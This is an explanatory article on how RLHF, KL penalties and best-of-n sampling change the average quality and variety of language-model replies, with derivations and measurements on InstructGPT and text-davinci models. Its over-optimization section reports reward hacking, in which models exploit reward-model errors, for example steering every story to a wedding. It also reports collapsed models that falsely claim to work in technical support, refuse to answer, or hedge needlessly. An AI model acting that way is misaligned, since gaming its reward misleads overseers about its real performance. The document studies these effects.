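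Some requests need a random choice, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of asking for a random number. A labeler who compares "42" with "97" has no good reason to prefer either, because randomness is a property of the whole set of answers. If chance or habit gives one number a slightly higher score, reinforcement learning will favor it. Casper and colleagues mention gender balance as another preference about distributions. A user may want about half of the doctors in a model's stories to be women, but a single story about one doctor can't show whether they are.

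This also makes the loss of variety easy to miss during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no measure of individual outputs can reveal such a collapse, because each output is good on the qualities measured. To detect it, a developer has to sample several replies to the same prompt and compare them, a step most standard training runs don't include.

A comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of output. Kind A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Kind B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise considers it worthless. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though its average rating is 1 and B's is 4. Comparisons therefore favor outputs with a high median over outputs with a high average.

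Training on comparisons could make the best replies rarer, for instance when an ambitious approach that sometimes succeeds brilliantly loses most of its comparisons to a safe one. The reward model scores each reply separately, though, so it can give the brilliant attempts a high score if it can distinguish them from the failures. The problem arises when the difference is too subtle for the reward model to detect, or when the labelers missed it themselves.

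### Disagreement and errors

OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Casper and colleagues list similar studies in which agreement ranged from 63% to 77%. Since most of OpenAI's comparisons were each judged by only one labeler, the data seldom showed which pairs labelers would disagree on.

The reward model combines all these judgments into one score. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a brief answer to a certain question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The loss is lowest when the brief answer scores 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 60%. That gap reflects the size of the majority, but maximizing the score discards this information, because the brief answer is always the better choice for the average labeler. The 40% get an answer they like less, and other users never see the detailed one.

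Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not been trained on. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had been trained on. The small difference suggests that the models had learned preferences that most of the team shared, although the team was small and its members had passed the same screening test.

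The reward models were 70% accurate, and much of their error came from disagreement among the labelers. If the labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, their 72.6% agreement would imply a split of about 84 to 16, and even a perfect predictor would be right only 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others, the highest possible accuracy would be about 73%. The reward models were therefore roughly 3 to 14 percentage points below the best possible result.

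### When narrowing is intended

Developers should want some narrowing. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the evidence available to the model makes it 80% likely. A model that samples its answers in proportion to that probability would answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. If the estimate is right, it would be correct only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Answering "yes" every time would raise that to 80%. Answering "probably" every time would be better, because each user would also learn how uncertain the answer is.

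Casper and colleagues make this argument using the example of a model that is 90% sure, and *Express Your Doubts* agrees that collapse may be optimal when a prompt asks for a prediction. In both cases, the model states its uncertainty within a single reply instead of showing it by varying its replies, so the user loses nothing from the low variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds a safety argument. Base models spread their probability so widely that they often write things no human would say, which is a serious problem when a model is used to predict people.

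The argument works only if the model's answers convey uncertainty. A model that always answers "yes" is right more often than one that samples, but users can no longer discover the 20% chance of error by asking several times. Training can also make a model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be smashed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

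Narrowing is much harder to justify when a user requests several replies and picks one. Someone naming a café may ask for a name ten times and choose a favorite. If the model gives its best name every time, the user has one option instead of ten. The value of the tenth name depends on the first nine, but the reward model scores it without them. Variety also matters when a program has a model solve a math problem many times and takes the most common answer, because the vote can't correct a mistake that every attempt repeats.

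The best setting for the KL penalty therefore depends on how people will use the model. A developer who tests different settings by having people rate single replies will tend to choose a setting that suits users who read only one reply. Raters who saw three replies at a time from each model might prefer a stronger penalty, at least for stories and ideas.

### Over-optimization

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary replies can still be badly wrong about unusual ones. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, and some replies do so only because the reward model scores them wrongly. As training continues, the score can keep rising after the replies start getting worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

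*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post written at Conjecture, describes two examples from OpenAI. In the first, researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for good summaries, and it summarized post after post using the same template, including the misspellings "postponees" and "thoghtwise". The second is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, about a model trained to write text with positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every story to a wedding party, and at least once it broke off a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

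In both examples, the replies became more alike and worse, but these effects have different causes. Maximizing the reward can make replies alike even when the reward is perfect, while it makes them worse only if the reward has errors. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* accepts that over-optimized models have low token entropy, but its authors know of no strong argument that reinforcement learning should in general narrow a model more than other fine-tuning does.

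Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimization systematically in 2022. In their experiment, as described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges in labeling the pairs of replies used to train other reward models. The researchers then optimized against one of these imperfect copies and tracked the gold score, which at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that over-optimization appears in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

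According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same pattern persists across model sizes and also affects methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. Some newer reward models reason in writing before they judge. They predict preferences on test data better than others do, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers train a model against them. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training.

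Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true quality of possible replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here a number, not the function in the loss). They prove that

gain in average quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. While K is the smaller, raising it from 2 to 8 doubles the possible gain, from 2σ to 4σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization has nothing more to draw on and risks exploiting errors.

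The limit set by the data rises slowly as the amount of data grows. If 2pM increases from a thousand to a million, the limit rises only from about 3.7σ to 5.3σ. The gain is also proportional to σ, so selecting among replies helps less when they are already similar in quality.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The replies came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its makers had already fine-tuned. A formula of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, both for best-of-n and for directly reweighting the replies. Because the gold model judged the replies, the experiments show how the gain depends on the amount of data, but not how large it would be for human readers.

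### How the strength of the penalty affects similarity

A stronger KL penalty should limit both over-optimization and the loss of variety, but also lower the reward somewhat. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off on LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta. Their method, also called SuperHF, replaces PPO with repeated imitation. In each round, the model writes a batch of replies (for example, 16), a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that reply with a penalty for moving away from its original distribution.

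The researchers compared two runs that differed only in the strength of the penalty. They measured similarity with METEOR, a score that compares the wording of two texts and was designed for checking machine translations.

| Penalty coefficient | Reward | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highest | Rose until the outputs were very similar |
| 0.35 | Slightly lower | Almost the same as for the base model |

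The penalty therefore preserved most of the measured variety with a small loss of reward. The collapsed models' habits included apologizing and refusing to answer, falsely claiming to work in technical support at a large company, and ending every reply with irrelevant platitudes. The researchers ran a further test with coefficients from 0 to 0.5, five runs for each, in which they also started from a version of LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on instructions. With that starting point, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and low similarity.

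High reward did not always mean better replies. When GPT-4 judged pairs of replies from eight models, both models trained with PPO did poorly, and so did the SuperHF model trained directly from the base model. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that these models had over-optimized the reward. The SuperHF model that started from the instruction-tuned version ranked first.

These results can't show what InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02 achieved. The similarity score compared outputs from the same collection of prompts, not necessarily replies to the same prompt. Although it can detect a model that apologizes whatever the prompt, it could miss one that gives the same answer each time it is asked a particular question.

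The two penalties also compare the model with the original in opposite directions. SuperHF's penalty grows without limit as the model stops giving replies the original model would have given. If a model started with four equally likely planets and now always says "Saturn", SuperHF's penalty would be infinite, while InstructGPT's would be 0.028. SuperHF's success in keeping outputs varied is therefore weak evidence that the penalty in ordinary RLHF does the same.

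## The arithmetic of average, spread and best replies

A higher average improves the best of many replies, but a narrower spread makes it worse. Which effect is larger depends on how many replies one draws.

### Two bell curves

Suppose the quality of a base model's replies to a prompt follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Fine-tuning changes the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the scale has no upper limit. For n independent draws from a bell curve,

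expected best of n = mean + standard deviation × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for n up to 100 million, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

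| Replies drawn | m(n) | Expected best, base model | Expected best, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.31 | 6.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

The models tie when 3 + 1.5m = 5 + 0.7m, which gives m = 2.5 and n close to 100. The tuned model is better with fewer draws than that, and the base model with more. The same crossover appears in single replies at a quality of 6.75, which both models have a 0.6% chance of reaching. The base model reaches 8 about once in 2,300 replies, compared with about once in 110,000 for the tuned model.

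The tie point is very sensitive to the tuned model's spread. It would come at about 18 draws if the standard deviation were 0.4, and at about 18,000 if it were 1.0.

The model also assumes that quality is a single number, that the draws are independent, and that both curves keep their exact shape far from the mean. If a base model gives a useless reply half the time, the quality of its replies doesn't follow a bell curve. Even when the shape looks right, the mean and standard deviation of a few dozen replies are a poor basis for predicting the best reply in a thousand.

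Another assumption is that someone can always identify the best reply. If a judge's scores contain a random error with standard deviation s, the expected true quality of the reply the judge picks is

mean + σ² / √(σ² + s²) × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. With an error of 1.5, as large as the base model's own spread, the tie moves from 100 draws to about 140. With an error of 3, it moves to about 12,000. Aouad and colleagues conclude from their experiments that optimizing against a reward model in general resembles this task of choosing among draws from a bell curve with the help of noisy comparisons.

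### The ideal result of RLHF

The bell curves show what would follow if fine-tuning narrowed the spread this much. To work out whether RLHF should narrow it this much, we need to know the distribution of replies it would produce if training worked perfectly.

Take a single prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability of reply y under the reference model, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. Without the pretraining term, RLHF looks for the distribution p that maximizes

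J(p) = Σ p(y) [r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y))]

where Σ is a sum over all possible replies. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley set out the solution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, rearrange it to r(y) = β ln(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z and substitute this into J. The terms with p₀ cancel, which leaves

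J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p\* are the same. J is therefore highest at p = p\*.

Ideal RLHF thus multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which p₀ is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen reader accepts the reply. With β = 1, p\* is the distribution of reference replies that one reader has accepted. With β = 0.5, two independent readers must accept each reply, and with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, fifty must accept it.

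### How the average and the spread change

It is convenient to write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Let M be the mean score under the tilted distribution and V its variance. Differentiating the formula for p\* shows how each probability changes as λ grows:

dp(y)/dλ = p(y) (r(y) − M)

A reply gains probability as long as its score is above the current mean. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up over all replies gives the change in the mean, and the same steps give the change in the variance:

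dM/dλ = Σ p(y) (r(y) − M)² = V

dV/dλ = Σ p(y) (r(y) − M)³

The mean rises at a rate equal to the variance, so RLHF can't improve a model whose replies all have the same score. The variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment, which measures asymmetry. This moment is positive if the scores have a long tail of unusually good replies, negative if they have a long tail of unusually bad ones, and zero if they are symmetric.

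The total rise in the mean is therefore the variance added up along the way from 0 to λ. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, checked this on sampled replies to math and programming problems and found that it held to within about a millionth. A common shortcut, multiplying λ by the starting variance, was substantially wrong once λ reached 2, because the variance changes as λ grows.

A bell curve is symmetric and stays a bell curve when tilted, so tilting moves it up by λσ² without narrowing it. Raising the invented base model's mean from 3 to 5 requires a λ of about 0.89. The standard deviation stays at 1.5 instead of falling to 0.7, so the expected best of 100 replies is 8.76 instead of 6.76.

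This shift has a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2, so the gain equals σ√(2 × KL), which is Aouad and colleagues' upper limit when comparison data are plentiful. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same limit for any reference model whose scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The square-root pattern that researchers observed in experiments therefore reflects a limit that the reference model sets and a better algorithm can't overcome.

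With other distributions of scores, the spread can grow or shrink. Suppose every reply scores either 0 (useless) or 1 (useful). If a share u of replies is useful, the variance is u(1 − u), which is largest when u is one half. GPT-3 answered the C code question about half the time, so by this measure any improvement would narrow the spread. On a prompt where only 10% of replies are useful, improvement would first raise the variance from 0.09 to 0.25 and would lower it only after more than half of the replies were useful.

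When scores have a maximum, a large enough λ always narrows the spread by concentrating probability on the highest-scoring replies rather than by cutting off the upper tail.

### High scores become more likely at every threshold

Choose any score t that some of the reference model's replies reach and others don't. Ideal RLHF always makes a score of at least t more likely. The proof compares the odds before and after tilting:

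new odds of reaching t = old odds × (average of exp(λr) among replies that reach t) / (average of exp(λr) among the others)

Every reply that reaches t has a factor exp(λr) of at least exp(λt), and every other reply has a factor below exp(λt). The fraction is therefore greater than 1, and the odds rise.

Because this holds at every threshold, the expected best score rises for any number of draws. Ideal RLHF with accurate scores can't turn the base model into the invented tuned model with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.7, because the chance of a reply with a quality of at least 7 falls from 0.38% to 0.21%.

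Mroueh shows that best-of-n also improves on the reference model at every quantile. If one draws seven replies from the invented base model and keeps the best, the kept replies have a mean of about 5.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.94, down from 1.5. The chance of reaching 7 still rises, from 0.4% to 2.6%. A model that imitated these replies perfectly would have a higher average, a narrower spread and a larger share of excellent replies than the base model.

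Tilting raises the average reward more than any other change with the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares it with best-of-n on an example with three possible outcomes, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4, which draws four times and keeps the best outcome, raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24, with a divergence of 0.42. Tilting with the same divergence raises it to about 0.32 and gives the highest-reward outcome a probability of 34%, compared with 19% for best-of-4.

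Many papers calculate the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which would be 0.64 here. Mroueh proves that this formula is in general only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also finds cases where the true divergence levels off as n grows. Comparisons that use the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model.

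### When the reward model misjudges excellent replies

The proof is about scores, so it applies to true quality only if the scores are accurate. Suppose 70% of a reference model's replies are useless, 28% are serviceable and 2% are excellent, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 2, a score of 1 multiplies a reply's probability by e², or 7.4, and a score of 2 multiplies it by e⁴, or 54.6, before dividing by Z. In the last column, the excellent replies are unusual, and the reward model mistakenly gives them all a 0.

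| | Reference model | Accurate scores | Excellent replies scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 70% | 18% | 25% |
| Serviceable | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Excellent | 2% | 28% | 0.7% |
| Mean quality | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Variance of quality | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Chance of an excellent reply in 50 draws | 64% | Over 99.9% | 30% |

With accurate scores, the average and the spread both increase, and excellent replies become 14 times as common. With the scoring error, the average still more than doubles, so a user who reads one reply would welcome the change. But the spread narrows, and a user who draws 50 replies is less than half as likely to find an excellent one.

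The error can also be partial. Suppose half of the excellent replies are conventional and get their correct score of 2, while the unusual half get a 0. Excellent replies then rise from 2% to about 17% of all replies, but the unusual ones fall from 1% to 0.3%. The upper tail grows but becomes less varied.

A reply gains probability only if it scores above the break-even point, (ln Z)/λ. In the column with the scoring error, that is about 0.51, so an excellent reply could be marked down from 2 to 0.6 and still become slightly more common.

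A weaker penalty raises the break-even score toward the highest score available, so a small scoring error that is harmless under mild optimization can nearly eliminate the best replies under strong optimization. If excellent replies are mistakenly scored 0.9 and serviceable ones 1, a λ of 2 still doubles the share of excellent replies to about 4%, but a λ of 50 cuts it to 0.05%.

Some attempts to prevent over-optimization could have the same effect. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score, μ − s²/(2β), for a reward model whose uncertainty about a score follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance s². Training on this lower score makes it harder for the language model to exploit scoring errors, but it also lowers the scores of unusual replies if the reward model is less certain about them.

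Suppose the reward model in the example gives excellent replies the correct average score of 2, with an uncertainty of one point. Their cautious score is then 1, and the share of excellent replies rises to only 5% instead of 28%.

### How the upper tail can shrink despite accurate scores

The proof compares the result of RLHF with its starting point, the SFT model. If SFT has made excellent replies rare, RLHF may not fully restore them. Suppose SFT changes the 70%, 28% and 2% in the example to 5%, 94.95% and 0.05%. Tilting with accurate scores and a λ of 2 then raises excellent replies to about 0.4%, which is eight times their share after SFT but a fifth of their original share.

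Actual training may also end far from the ideal distribution. OpenAI's training drew roughly eight replies per prompt, so a reply with a 2% chance on each draw would fail to appear about 85% of the time. Training could then make that reply more likely only through what the model learned from other replies.

Zhou and colleagues measured a related problem on three open base models. They calculated a training update from 16 replies to each of 128 math problems, then compared its effect with the ideal tilt. On 48 other replies to the same problems, the match was about a ninth as close as on the original 16, though still clearly better than chance. Most of the update fitted the particular replies drawn, which makes it easy to lose good replies by accident.

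InstructGPT's settings also suggest that training stopped well short of the ideal. If the SFT model's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the ideal average gain at a β of 0.02 would be 50 points. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points. Real scores probably have a ceiling that the bell curve lacks, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

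*Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore treats the ideal distribution as only suggesting what happens in practice. It cites Gao's experiments, in which an explicit KL penalty gave a higher reward model score at the same divergence but no additional true reward. Stopping early had much the same effect as the penalty.

Finally, the ideal distribution treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a cautious tone raises the score on 95 prompts and lowers it on five. Training may make the model cautious on all 100, making the best replies to those five rarer even though the reward model scores them correctly. An average over all prompts would not show this loss.

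### Whether the objective itself calls for collapse

Even when the best scores become more common, the replies that achieve them may become very similar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this loss of variety is often what the objective specifies, so that perfect training would produce it too. Their argument uses the ratio between the ideal probabilities of two replies, in which Z cancels:

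p\*(y₁) / p\*(y₂) = p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

The ratio of two replies' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally probable. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same advantage makes it 148 times as likely, which is why the other three ringed planets in the earlier example would keep only about 2% of the probability.

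Some training methods make the ratio more extreme by regularly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on a different kind of generative model, shows that the tilts then add up. The ideal result after ten rounds with a λ of 2 is the same as after one round with a λ of 20.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every reply the reference model can give above zero, and calls this avoiding mode collapse. That result and the argument above follow from the same formula, although they appear to conflict. When the penalty is weak, the guarantee has little practical value, because a user will never see a reply with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

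When rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the two replies keep their original ratio. In mathematics, for example, developers commonly give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a 0. With those rewards, if the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the ideal model does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward replies have a high probability. But keeping the ratio doesn't change the variety among correct answers, so it can't explain why a fine-tuned model would have less of it than the model it started from.

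If the rarer of two replies has the higher reward, β determines which one the ideal model is more likely to give. In one simulation, the common reply had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1. According to the formula, the more likely reply should change at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues also examined the KL penalty in the opposite direction, which SuperHF uses. They found that it doesn't guarantee variety either, although it can preserve more. In the planet example, their formula for this penalty leaves the other three planets with 14% of the probability instead of 2%.

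Their experiments support only part of the theory. In one, they trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave the same reward for either number in the right format. In all but one run with ordinary training, the model ended up giving a single number every time. In most runs it was 1, which the original model preferred. Equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the original model almost never said 2, the collapse must have come at least partly from imperfect training. For example, one number may have been sampled more often by chance, and later updates may have reinforced the difference.

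In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, then counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each creative question.

| Model | Reward on the test | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary training, GRPO method | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary training, RLOO method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| Modified rewards, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
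| Modified rewards, opposite KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers, by less than the margin of error of about 0.25, but a measure of how far apart the answers were in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. So the severe collapse that the formula allows did not occur in this more realistic setting, perhaps because training stopped early.

The modified rewards come from a method that GX-Chen and colleagues call mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It sets a threshold for a good reply and gives a bonus to good replies that the reference model rarely produces. The bonus is just large enough to make all good replies equally likely in the ideal distribution, so excellent replies are no more likely than those that only just pass. If a developer sets the threshold too low, the model may gain variety but produce its best replies less often.

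## What was measured on OpenAI's own models

OpenAI published detailed measurements of how much fine-tuning improved GPT-3's average reply, but little about how much the replies varied. Most of the evidence about variety comes from outside researchers who sampled OpenAI's models between 2022 and early 2024. Hardly anyone can repeat their tests now. Besides the three models it withdrew in January 2024, OpenAI removed code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series, from general access in 2023, and it has replaced the version of ChatGPT that people tested early that year.

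### How much the average reply improved

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% (±3) of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 their best introductory text, which included worked examples, labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% (±4) of the time. Better prompting therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between 85% and an even split.

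The labelers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. For these customers' requests, fine-tuning improved the replies more than making the model over 100 times larger did. The labelers most preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the introductory text, and plain GPT-3.

The test could have favored InstructGPT because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it, and the labelers had also supplied training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and with new labelers who had supplied no training data. The results were similar in both cases.

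Fine-tuning also made failures less common. On tasks where a reply should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also better at obeying explicit limits, such as a required number of paragraphs, and less likely to attempt the wrong task.

A model can raise its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, by repeating a single safe reply. In one version, the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The SFT model's answers were then true 85% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Only 21% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 24% for GPT-3, presumably because the SFT model often declined to comment. InstructGPT's answers were true 61% of the time and both true and informative 32%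 of the time.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate is the chance that one reply from the first model beats one reply from the second. It depends on the average and spread of each model's replies, so very different distributions can produce the same win rate. For example, if GPT-3's replies follow the invented bell curve used earlier, each of the two tuned models in the table would beat it 85% of the time.

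| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a quality of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| Narrow tuned model | 4.64 | 0.5 | About one in a million |
| Wide tuned model | 5.20 | 1.5 | About 12% |

An 85% win rate is consistent with both the narrow model, which almost never produces excellent replies, and the wide one, which produces them about 30 times as often as GPT-3.

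The labelers' ratings from 1 to 7 could have revealed more about the spread in quality, because one can count how many replies received a 1 or a 7. But the chart in OpenAI's 2022 announcement gives only a score for each model and size, on an axis labeled from 2 to 5. Ouyang and colleagues also chart the ratings by model in an appendix, where they note that the results largely match the labelers' preferences. Even a full count of the ratings would mix variation in the quality of replies to the same prompt with variation between prompts, since some prompts are harder than others. To separate the two, labelers would have to rate several replies to the same prompt.

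OpenAI also used ratings of single replies to help choose the strength of the KL penalty. People rated the replies highest with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, while both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

OpenAI evaluated GPT-4 in much the same way. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), labelers compared one reply from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5 for each of 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them.

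For the sample replies in their appendix, Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for InstructGPT, because GPT-3 performs poorly at high temperatures. Comparing the models at these settings would understate how much more varied GPT-3's replies are, since the lower temperature reduces their variety.

### How certain the models were at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues' tests for social bias also measured how certain each model was. One test, Winogender, has 120 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" in a sentence about a mechanic who called to say a repair was finished. Another, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs that differ in other details, such as a person's name. For each pair, the researchers calculated how a model divided its probability between the two sentences and took the entropy in bits, which ranges from 0 when the model puts all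 its probability on one sentence to 1 when it splits it evenly.

The table gives the averages for the largest models. In the rows marked "respectful", the prompt began with an instruction to complete the sentence politely and without bias.

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
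| Winogender, respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

The SFT model had the lowest entropy in every row. On Winogender without an instruction, its entropy corresponds to a split of about 89% to 11%, compared with 79% to 21% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's entropy was no lower than GPT-3's on plain sentences, but it was lower when an instruction came first. One would expect this from the pretraining term, which applies only to ordinary text.

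The table's columns aren't successive stages of one model, because reinforcement learning started from the separate SFT model trained for two epochs. The table therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning restored any entropy. The test also involves only choosing between two given sentences, which is much simpler than writing a reply. Still, three of these models came from the same base model, so their differences from GPT-3 are effects of fine-tuning.

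### The dispute over text-davinci-002

The debate about mode collapse in OpenAI's models began in 2022, when a researcher at Conjecture noticed that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time it was given the same prompt. Asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it usually replied that the question had no one answer and that people had to decide for themselves. It often gave a single token a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3, davinci, gave much more varied replies.

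The repetition was hard to disrupt. When the researcher changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue at a temperature of zero, it often returned to almost the same ending, and in one case the last sentence was identical. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, so it brings back nonsensical alternatives along with sensible ones.

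The researcher also asked for random numbers between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. But the form of the prompt had a large effect. When it looked like a Python session that printed a random number, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

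The researcher, like many others, at first blamed RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which uses only imitation. The observations remained valid, but they were now evidence that a model could become this repetitive without itself being trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison also used the wrong base model, davinci instead of code-davinci-002. This probably matters less for the random numbers, because the two models usually gave similar predictions.

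Other researchers at Conjecture then compared the base model, code-davinci-002, with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On the original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On another prompt, it had the lowest entropy of the three, though that comparison is weak because text-davinci-002 mostly didn't answer with a number.

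The researchers also reran a test with a story about a lawyer for an AI system, and found that a repeated plot isn't necessarily a result of fine-tuning. In text-davinci-002's versions, the lawyer kept walking out soon after the story began, which had looked like an effect of fine-tuning. But somebody also left in six of ten continuations by davinci, the base model, and three others got stuck repeating a few sentences. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which itself makes outputs more alike.

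These results contradict the claim that RLHF always lowers token entropy. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because they cover only a few prompts and mostly a single token of each reply. The researchers also argued that RLHF's KL penalty should keep the entropy close to the base model's. But a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's would hardly prevent short answers from collapsing, as in the example of the planets with rings. OpenAI did not publish the strength of the penalty for text-davinci-003.

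A critic objected that token entropy was the wrong measure, because replies can differ at every token and still have the same content. The over-optimized model that turned every story into a wedding party might have had normal token entropy in the text leading up to the party. In the earlier prime-number example, the choice between "7" and "seven" added token entropy but no variety of content.

The critic also reported that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's, the opposite of the pattern in the random numbers. The Conjecture researchers accepted that the effect was hard to measure. They had tried comparing the meaning of replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, but gave up because the embeddings of similar replies often appeared far apart.

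### The same content in different words

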